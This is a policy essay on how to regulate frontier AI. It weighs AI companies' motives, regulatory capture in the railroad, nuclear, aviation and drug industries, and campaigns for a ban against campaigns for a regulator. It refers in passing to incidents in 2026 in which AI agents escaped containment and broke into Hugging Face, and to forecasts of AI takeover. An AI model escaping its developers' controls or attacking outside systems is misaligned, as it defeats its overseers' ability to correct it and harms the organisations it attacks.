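The timing of the companies' proposals doesn't show whether they are trying to avoid stricter regulation or are sincerely concerned about AI's risks. Anthropic circulated its draft after the FRONTIER Act had appeared and shortly before an election that Democrats looked likely to win, which seems to suggest the first motive. Mowshowitz accused the company of trying to get state laws preempted while Republicans still controlled Congress. But the attack on Hugging Face and other escapes happened in the same months, and they would have alarmed a sincere company too.

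The best evidence of real concern is that Anthropic has made some sacrifices. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of investors' views.

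A company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also have a reason to ask for a law instead of acting on its own. If it slowed alone, its rivals would pass it, and if they all agreed to slow together, they might break antitrust law. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. However, a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would ask for the same law.

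These motives can coexist, and a chief executive may not share his lobbyists' priorities. On the present evidence, Anthropic seems to take the danger seriously but to be reluctant to let the government stop the company, at least under this president. A wish to avoid stricter rules better explains OpenAI's record. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 when the bill had a real chance of becoming law, and the mandatory test it proposed in June 2026 would still let the company decide whether to release a model.

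Bullock has suggested a good test, which is to write the strong bill that Amodei describes and ask Anthropic whether it supports it. Lori Trahan's revised bill could test the preemption motive almost immediately, because it would let states keep stricter laws, and a company that mainly wanted uniform rules would oppose it. Adding licensed evaluators and a power to halt training would show which companies were only trying to avoid something stricter. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on but not what it asked for, so they won't settle the matter. Private drafts and suggested amendments reveal much more, as October's leak showed. Anthropic could provide some evidence without waiting for Congress by extending its own waiting period from 14 days to the 60 that Amodei wants to impose on everyone.

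## Regulatory capture, and regulators that industry helped to create

A federal AI regulator would be much less useful if it came to serve AI companies instead of the public, a problem called regulatory capture. Companies in several industries have heavily influenced their regulators, but this hasn't always led to weak rules.

### What counts as capture

The best-known theory of regulatory capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", although he never used the phrase itself, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He drew on Mancur Olson's argument about small groups: producers can reward politicians with donations and later jobs, while most consumers aren't paying attention (ProMarket, 2021).

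Stigler mainly expected companies to use regulation against competitors. Even useful rules can put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. The economist Sam Peltzman points out that large drug companies can afford to prove their drugs safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). David Sacks's complaint that Anthropic wants protection from smaller rivals applies Stigler's theory to AI.

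An industry can also use its influence to weaken the rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), and suggest that it may explain why federal banking agencies stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks in the 1990s and early 2000s. Corrosive capture seems the greater danger in AI now, because a halt to training would cost the leading developers far more than competition from a startup would.

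Regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. An official may hope for a job at a company or fear its lawyers. A regulator that relies on companies for information may see only what they choose to show it. Officials can also adopt an industry's outlook without noticing, after years of working with its people. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture.

Because such influence is hard to observe, people often infer capture from results. If a rule helped an industry, they assume that the industry was behind it. Stigler recommended this kind of reasoning, but another economist, Roger Noll, objected that every regulation benefits someone, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss want anyone alleging capture to do three things:

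- Say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute.
- Show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

Hardly any case passes this test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted competition between American airlines until the late 1970s, comes closest, but find even the evidence for that case incomplete. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* concludes that probably no case has proof everyone would accept. The test is useful for historians, but too strict for a legislator designing a new agency, who has to guard against capture before anyone can prove it.

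Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if it makes regulation less useful but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with none. In the conclusion to the same book, they say that most regulation is probably weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. A weak AI regulator could do more harm than this suggests, though, if the law that created it also blocked stricter state laws, or if voters concluded that Congress had dealt with the problem. Those losses should also be counted when judging whether capture is weak or strong.

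### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to regulate railroads. Farmers and merchants had demanded action against high and unequal rates, but some railroad leaders also saw advantages in regulation. Railroads had been losing money in price wars, and a commission might steady their rates. William H. Vanderbilt, who ran the New York Central, and the company's lawyer, Chauncey Depew, were early supporters of regulation, according to *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history from the Mises Institute that readily attributes reform to business interests.

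The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned secret discounts and required railroad rates to be "reasonable and just". The Interstate Commerce Commission, which the act created, could order a railroad to change its practices, but it had to go to court if the railroad refused. In December 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who became US attorney general a few months later, advised the railroad president Charles Perkins to keep the commission rather than seek the law's repeal. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to grow friendlier to the railroads with age and become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

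Scholars have quoted this letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one interested lawyer expected, and the ICC's record supports them. The commission was weak at first largely because of court rulings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that it had no power to set rates, and railroads won 15 of the 16 ICC cases the court decided between 1887 and 1905. Congress gave the commission power over maximum rates in 1906, and in 1911 the commission refused large rate increases that the railroads wanted.

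Olney's prediction came closer to the truth decades later. In 1935, with the railroads' support, Congress put trucking under the ICC, which then made it hard for new trucking companies to enter the business. This protected both railroads and established truckers from competition. Congress removed most of these controls in 1980 and abolished the commission in 1995. An AI agency could likewise start with too little power to matter, or gain power and use it to protect the companies it knows best.

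### Nuclear power

A 1954 law gave the Atomic Energy Commission the conflicting jobs of promoting civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. The commission could refuse a license, but it also wanted the industry to grow. Its safety advisers came mostly from its own laboratories and from reactor makers such as General Electric and Westinghouse, because hardly anyone else understood reactors. In 1972, at hearings on emergency cooling systems, some researchers from the commission's own laboratories testified that its safety rules rested on doubtful assumptions. Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

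Separating the two jobs wasn't enough. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission blamed both the NRC and the industry. That December, the utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but has shared them among the utilities' chief executives, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

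INPO lacks the NRC's power to close a plant. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change its management, and the top executives left. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year around 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, and no American plant has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island. INPO contributed to this improvement, as did stricter NRC rules and better equipment.

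The system still came close to failing in 2002, when workers at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the pressure. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run into February. The agency's inspector general found that it did so in large part to spare the company the cost. The company later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition. The NRC's decision to allow the delay comes close to meeting the Carpenter and Moss test.

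Like nuclear utilities, AI companies have a reason to watch each other, because a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. But most utilities served separate regions and lost nothing by showing a neighbor how they ran a plant. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer could take a valuable idea back to their own company. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would need inspectors who didn't work for a rival, and backing from an agency that could stop a project.

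### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has always relied on aircraft makers' employees for some of its safety checks, because it could never hire enough engineers to do them all. For many years it appointed these employees itself, and they reported to FAA staff. In 2005, after an advisory committee with many industry members recommended the change, the FAA let large manufacturers choose and manage them. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this work, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

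The 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful late in development, and some FAA officials who needed to know didn't find out. The FAA also agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157.

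Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. The industry had also lobbied for the FAA to delegate more safety work to manufacturers, and Congress encouraged this in a law that took effect weeks before the first crash. In December 2020, Congress reversed course and required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do safety work on its behalf. It also made it an offense for managers to interfere with them.

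Delegation had sometimes worked well. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, accidents on US passenger airlines killed only one passenger through the end of 2018. Boeing's employees could check familiar parts against standards that engineers had refined over decades, and the FAA knew what to look for. The arrangement failed with a new system whose dangers Boeing understood better than the FAA did. Nearly everything about a frontier AI model is new in that sense, so the FAA's earlier success with delegation is a poor guide to how it would work for AI.

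### Drug approval

Drug companies are at least as involved in regulating their products as Boeing was, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much stricter rules. In 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress gave the FDA the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market. In June 1962, industry lawyers helped senators weaken a bill that would have strengthened the law. Weeks later, Americans learned that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the US market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Congress then restored much of what the senators had removed, and companies have since had to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe.

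Drug companies design, run and pay for their trials, usually after discussing the plans with the FDA. When they apply for approval, they know far more about the drug than the agency does. But they must hand over the data, which FDA staff often reanalyze, and they can't sell the drug until the agency is satisfied. If evidence is missing, the company bears the cost of the delay. That gives it a strong reason to produce information, whereas Boeing's managers had reasons to keep the FAA from asking more questions.

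Most proposals for AI instead put the burden of proof on the government. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft would both require it to show that a catastrophe was imminent before it could stop a model, so a lack of evidence would usually help the developer.

The FDA has its own failures. It approved the painkiller OxyContin in 1995 with a label suggesting that the drug's slow release made abuse less likely, and the official who oversaw the review later took a job with the manufacturer. Strict approval also delays useful drugs, and patients who die waiting attract less attention than patients harmed by a bad drug. Still, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss, found that capture was far from complete at the FDA and the other agencies it examined.

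AI regulation also could not fully copy the FDA. Doctors can test whether a drug lowers blood pressure by giving it to some patients, giving others a placebo and comparing the results. Nobody has an equally trusted test of whether an AI system will stay under human control. An AI agency with the FDA's powers might have to choose between approving models on weak evidence and approving almost none.

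### Evidence of capture in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how AI companies influence American policy. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks. They didn't contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked each expert what AI regulation should achieve, then showed them a list of ways that companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

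| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the US an AI race with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Supplying computing power that universities can't afford |
| Managing information | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
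| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a "cool tech CEO" |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 | Large numbers of industry comments on a federal AI framework |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They were more worried about weak rules, or none, than about rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed how rules would affect competition, and one of them said worries about barriers to entry don't apply to "billion-dollar training runs". Stigler's version of capture therefore seemed less likely to them than corrosive capture.

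The sample was small and not random, and the list the researchers showed the experts may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before AI companies and investors put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterms, so donations would probably rank higher today. The experts disagreed about the public interest too. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in a majority of interviews. With so little agreement, it would be hard to show that a policy had moved away from the public interest, as Carpenter and Moss require.

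Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, looked for them in 100 news articles, and found 249 instances. Companies and officials most often justified these activities by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. But the researchers had chosen articles about AI policy, and they say they did not try to measure how much capture there is. Their definition is also broad enough to include breaking copyright or privacy law, which may be wrong but doesn't mean that a company controls its regulator. Capture is evidently hard to recognize even for people who have agreed on a list of what to look for. Working separately, the two people reading each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion afterward.

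In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing agencies through public comments alone.

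That result fits the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. It is less reassuring about private influence, because a company that can meet officials in person has less need to fill a public comment with citations, and counting citations can't show what a company left out.

### Why regulators need the companies' advice

Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because regulators need industry's expertise. Frontier developers know how they trained their models, what the models did in testing and which safeguards failed. In July, OpenAI held the records of what its escaped agents had done, and no government official could have reconstructed the episode without those records. A regulator that refused to talk to the companies would probably write rules that were easy to evade or that banned harmless work.

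But the companies that supply this expertise have their own interests, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited their employer. Companies prefer to argue about technical details, the staffer said, because they have all the numbers. Their knowledge is a good reason to hear them on whether a test works, but it gives them no special authority on how large a risk of catastrophe the public should accept, and a regulator shouldn't leave that more important decision to engineers.

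Groups other than AI companies may also try to influence an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, warns that lawyers, doctors, schools and media companies could use one to protect themselves from AI that does their work. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the agency to catastrophic dangers, because the agency would then have little authority to restrict AI that does legal work, for example.

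### Safeguards against capture

The best-tested safeguard is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomized trial with the state's regulator. For half the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

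Congress could copy this for AI by having the Commerce Department assign evaluators at random, instead of letting developers choose them as the FRONTIER Act would. Random assignment would work less well while so few organizations can test a frontier model. A developer would soon know all of them, and an evaluator might go easy on a company that could hire it for other work. Banning evaluators from taking such work would help.

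Government testers are the other way to get independent information. They also give officials the knowledge to question an outside evaluator's report, which the FAA lacked with the 737 MAX. The NRC stations inspectors at every nuclear plant and normally moves them after at most seven years, partly so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. An AI agency could do the same inside the main laboratories. It would run out of new places to send people fairly quickly because there are only a few large developers, but rotating inspectors among three companies would still be better than leaving them at one for a decade.

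Companies could pay for testers without controlling them. Drug companies' fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's work on reviewing drugs, but the agency negotiates the fee program's terms with the industry every five years, including how fast it reviews applications. Approvals have become much faster since the fees began in 1992. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, the co-editor of the book on capture, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. The NRC is the better model for AI. It also gets nearly all its money from the companies it regulates, but Congress sets its budget, and the companies can't bargain over inspections in return. If five developers each spent just enough on AI to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier, a 1 percent charge on that spending would raise about $167 million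 a year, more than the $100 million Congress has considered for CAISI.

It would be harder to limit movement between the agency and the companies. There is some evidence that future jobs affect officials' decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Federal law already bars many former senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but it doesn't stop them from joining a company it regulates. A two-year ban on taking such jobs would be stronger, but it would also discourage the people the agency most needs from joining it. Paying former officials during the waiting period would make the ban easier to accept. The case for rules on shares is clearer. Nobody should evaluate Anthropic's models while holding Anthropic stock, and federal conflict-of-interest law already forbids most such cases.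 One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that government ethics reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because the reviewers don't know the companies well enough.

Open advisory meetings make it harder for an agency to hide a bad decision, but they can't prevent one. In November 2020, ten of the 11 outside experts advising the FDA on Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, voted that the main trial did not show that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it seven months later. Because the vote was public, the approval caused an outcry, three of the advisers resigned and Congress investigated. The investigators found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with the manufacturer. Most of the experts in the AI interviews also doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence much. An AI agency would also have to close some meetings, because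 it would be dangerous to discuss in public how a model helps to build a biological weapon. Companies would ask it to close many more to protect trade secrets.

These measures do little about officials who sincerely share the industry's outlook. Many of those interviewed thought targeted measures against this cultural capture were unlikely to work. The most practical protection may be to have more than one regulator, so that a company has to persuade all of them. Federal banking agencies removed that protection when they blocked state mortgage laws in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Lori Trahan's revised outline would preserve it for AI, because California or New York could act when the federal government would not.

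## How these limits bear on the choice between pausing and regulating

Some people who expect a ban to fail still think someone should demand one, while others would put all their effort into a regulator instead. Even if the two groups agree about the votes in Congress and what inspectors could find, they may disagree about whether campaigning for a regulator makes a later ban more or less likely.

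### Four positions and who holds them

Amodei favors regulation because he thinks a pause is both out of reach and unwise. In his November essay he argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, so he would rather change their methods than stop them. He relies partly on his "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company spread to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. A law would extend good practices to companies that don't respond to such pressure.

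This position assumes that a regulator avoids the obstacles a pause would face. But in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) thinks the structure of the global frontier weakens traditional regulation of AI development. He thinks governments can regulate how people use AI, and already do. A regulator that slowed American companies would raise the same objection about China as a pause would. A regulator may be easier to establish than a pause mainly because it would do less to slow development.

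Others would regulate first so that governments can stop development later if they need to. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid overregulation for now while they build the capacity to regulate well. LawAI, where both work, says this approach assumes that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what its dangers will be, that governments will have to oversee it in some way, and that the institutions to do so will take years to build. Winter and Bullock worry that strict early rules, including moratoriums, would push development to countries with less oversight. They also object that a policy based on uncertainty about the risks gives little guidance on what to restrict.

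Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He is fairly pessimistic about restraint in practice, especially between countries, but he says that rejecting it altogether means planning to die in any scenario where humanity needs restraint to survive.

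Regulating first may take too long. Paul Christiano led safety work at the agency now called CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) sees a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years, and some risk within six to 12 months. He therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, until governments and companies have the means to slow development later. If the FRONTIER Act became law next July, the first outside report on a very large developer might not arrive until the end of 2029, just after his three years are up. If he is even roughly right, it is a bad plan to build the means to slow AI development without slowing down first.

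Other people want to demand a ban because they fear that weak rules would relieve the pressure for strong ones. The best argument for this comes from Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project who don't entirely share the conclusion. Their essay, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026), criticizes laws that require a company to convince auditors that each model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make that case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and the pressure to keep going will be great, so they expect auditors to approve dangerous models, which they call "safetywashing". The public might then see the official approval and stop asking for more. But Westover and Sheffield would accept strict domestic limits as a stopgap while governments sought an international ban.

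Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is less willing to compromise. He compares AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

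Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, has used existing rules as an excuse not to legislate. At the Labour Party conference in September, he said the United Kingdom had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the power and data centers to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). Neither obstacle would stop a team in London from designing a model and training it in an American data center.

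Some campaigners expect that demanding a ban will lead to better regulation even if the ban fails. Holly Elmore defended a version of this view in September 2023, during a debate on pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI. In *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, she argued that public campaigning and quieter work with officials help each other. An official who has just heard a demand to stop AI may find licensing moderate. Elmore did want a pause, and her sincerity matters because officials have little reason to make concessions to a demand they know is a bluff.

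Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, replied in effect that such a campaign might succeed and do harm. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argued that safety researchers learn by working with more capable models, and that development would move to less careful countries. She also feared that capability would jump suddenly after the pause ended, because developers would have better hardware by then. If she is right, a ban could do more harm than good, and demanding one as a bargaining position would make sense only if the demand were never met.

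### What a point of probability is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the way the two campaigns interact. Suppose that a ban would cut the risk of catastrophe by 80 percent and a regulator would cut it by 10 percent. Let $b$ and $r$ be the percentage points that some effort adds to the chances of a ban and of a regulator. The expected reduction in risk, in percent, is roughly

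$$\text{score} = 0.8b + 0.1r$$

Raising the probability of a ban by one percentage point is therefore worth as much as raising the probability of a regulator by eight. The table is based on the assumption that the same money and time could add either one point to a ban's chances or five to a regulator's.

| Campaign and its side effect | Ban | Regulator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a ban, no side effect | +1 | 0 | 0.8 |
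| For a regulator, no side effect | 0 | +5 | 0.5 |
| For a regulator, which makes a ban less likely | −1 | +5 | −0.3 |
| For a regulator, which makes a ban more likely | +1 | +5 | 1.3 |
| For a ban, which makes a regulator less likely | +1 | −5 | 0.3 |

The regulator campaign is the worst choice in the table if it lowers the ban's chances by one point and the best if it raises them by one point. It does more harm than good if it lowers the ban's chances by more than 0.625 points. A campaign for a ban would have to lower the regulator's chances by eight points before its own score fell to zero.

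These results don't depend on how likely a ban is to begin with. A ban with a 2 percent chance can still be the better cause if effort can raise that to 3 percent. The invented risk reductions affect the results, though, and they are easy to dispute. A regulator that could halt training might cut the risk by 20 percent instead of 10, and raising its chance by five points would then score 1.0, more than the ban campaign. If better algorithms made a ban unenforceable after a few years, it might cut the risk by only 40 percent, and the ban campaign would score 0.4. Anyone who prefers one campaign should therefore say what kind of regulator and what kind of ban they have in mind.

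The side effects depend on what the regulator's law says. A duty to report incidents could help a ban by revealing dangers to the public, or at least to officials. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported July's escape to the European Commission's AI Office as well as to the public. A later government could also use a legal power to halt training. But a law that displaced state rules would remove the states as places where stricter limits could start. The FRONTIER Act has both kinds of features, so a supporter of a ban could reasonably want to amend it before deciding whether to oppose it.

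### What research on radical wings shows

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate, to test whether a movement's radical wing helps or hurts its moderates. The presence of a radical group increased support for a moderate group in the same movement, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

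The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, rather than radical aims, so it supports Elmore less than it seems to. Supporters of an AI ban have a radical aim but have mostly used ordinary tactics (bills, advertisements, marches and lawsuits). The experiments therefore give little reason to think that demanding a ban will make a regulator more popular.

Later research on tactics is mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented newspaper articles about protests. In a British experiment with 485 participants, where the articles were about a university cutting its sustainable catering, a radical wing raised support for the moderates. In an American experiment with 455 participants, where the articles were about fracking, a radical wing lowered support for the radicals. In the American experiment, participants who already sympathized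 with the movement's cause reacted more strongly.

A real campaign also provides some evidence. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The survey followed people for only about two weeks, so it can't show whether the extra support lasted.

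Extreme tactics can also damage the cause itself. Willer, Matthew Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff ran six earlier experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion. Protests that people saw as harmful or highly disruptive made them identify less with the cause, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The two sets of results are compatible, since a radical group can make itself unpopular while making moderate groups in the same movement more attractive. For someone who values a ban eight times as much as a regulator, though, that would be a very bad trade.

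This evidence all concerns public opinion, and a ban campaign might affect Congress differently. A company facing a serious threat of a ban could decide to accept licensing. Anthropic's October draft would have let the government block a model only in an emergency, but at the end of November its chief executive asked for much stronger powers. The Sanders-Casar bill, which was under consideration throughout, may have contributed to this change, but critics of the draft who wanted a stronger regulator rather than a ban probably contributed more.

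### Whether calling a ban infeasible makes it so

A forecast about politics can affect what it forecasts. Sixty senators might want to ban superintelligence, but each might be willing to say so publicly only if at least 30 others did too. If they all expect silence, nobody speaks, and anyone counting supporters finds almost none. If something convinces 31 of them to speak together, the other 29 follow. Both outcomes are stable, and a respected person who says a ban is infeasible helps keep the senators silent.

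Grace described a similar silence among people who worried about AI. When she wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022, she thought the subject was almost taboo. People would spend fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence, she wrote, but dismiss the idea of stopping others from building a dangerous one because it meant coordinating too many people. She wasn't sure that any particular slowdown was wise, but she objected that people who accepted enormous difficulty in technical work treated political difficulty as a reason not to try.

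She also suspected that people have a bad habit of treating every force as either zero or infinite. If a halt can't last forever, they count it as no time at all, and if a rule wouldn't stop every dangerous project, they call it worthless. Several arguments against a ban have this form. Even if inspectors could find secret data centers for only five years, researchers would still gain that time.

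Slowing down became a much more common goal among AI safety researchers after Grace's essay, and the Future of Life Institute published its open letter three months later. Sanders and Casar had a bill within four years. One essay can't be credited with all of this, since ChatGPT had appeared about three weeks before it. But these events show that an idea can go from nearly unmentionable to draft legislation quite fast, though they don't show that the legislation can pass.

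Most people who call a ban infeasible are not trying to prevent one. In *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, Scribner (2026) correctly wrote in Axios that the ways to stop AI doom "face tremendous roadblocks". Some of these roadblocks don't depend on what people expect. Trump can veto a bill whatever commentators say about its prospects, and a more efficient training method weakens a compute limit even if everyone believes in the limit. Until January 2029, then, calling an American ban infeasible is mostly an accurate description of the obstacle posed by Trump's veto.

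After that, the claim that a ban is politically infeasible could become more self-fulfilling. Presidential candidates will choose their positions over the next two years, and in August several of them avoided Axios's question about halting AI. If donors and journalists treat a ban as a fringe idea, a cautious candidate will leave it out of their platform and then lack a mandate for it in 2029. Xi and the next American president could similarly each decline to propose a treaty because people say the other would refuse.

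Exaggerating a ban's chances can also do harm. Carlsmith warns that a badly designed or badly executed attempt at restraint could cause a backlash, or turn AI into a partisan issue, without making anyone safer. An honest forecast gives a probability and a date, such as "a 3 percent chance before 2029." A senator can use that to judge how much work remains, but could take the word "infeasible" as a reason not to try.

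The same problem affects claims that superintelligence is inevitable. In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, urged the industry to reconsider this assumption, Common Dreams reported. William Fithian, the Berkeley statistician who supports a hardwired pause, pointed out that Wang hadn't offered to slow down at Meta or asked the government to intervene. An executive who questions the assumption can still help make it true by continuing to develop the technology.

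### What politicians said after the break-ins

The break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 changed which proposals politicians were willing to make in public, but some positions had begun to shift earlier. In early May, the Trump administration was considering government review of new models, after spending its first year dismantling Biden's safety policies. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) noted that a bad review would not necessarily block a release. The FRONTIER Act came out in July but grew from a June draft, so the break-ins explain only part of that bill.

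By 24 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had disclosed that agents had escaped their containment. That day Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia congressman on a House subcommittee for cybersecurity, gave the main speech at a Washington event on the failures. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, which co-hosted it, said that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough. He wanted mandatory reporting and investigation of incidents, and a clearer view of how companies use models internally.

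The biggest change was that people wanted to regulate how companies train and test AI models. Most earlier proposals aimed to check a model before customers could use it. But *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company that was still testing them. It also cites a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, likewise wanted safeguards for "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". A politician who accepts that training and testing can be dangerous would find it much easier to support a law that halts them.

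Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors as his two reasons for taking a harder position in September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sanders and Casar went further, citing the incidents when they proposed their ban. In late November, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that pausing advanced development and banning superintelligence had to be part of Congress's "top priority", and that it could not wait until 2027. Her support brings the number of known supporters in the next Congress from four to five.

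The break-ins weren't the only cause. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the same period, and opposing technology companies was popular in the election campaign then under way. The most powerful politicians also changed their positions the least. Trump spent September promising to encourage AI, Democratic leaders left a ban off their agenda, and Burnham offered a compact instead of supporting Sobel's bill.

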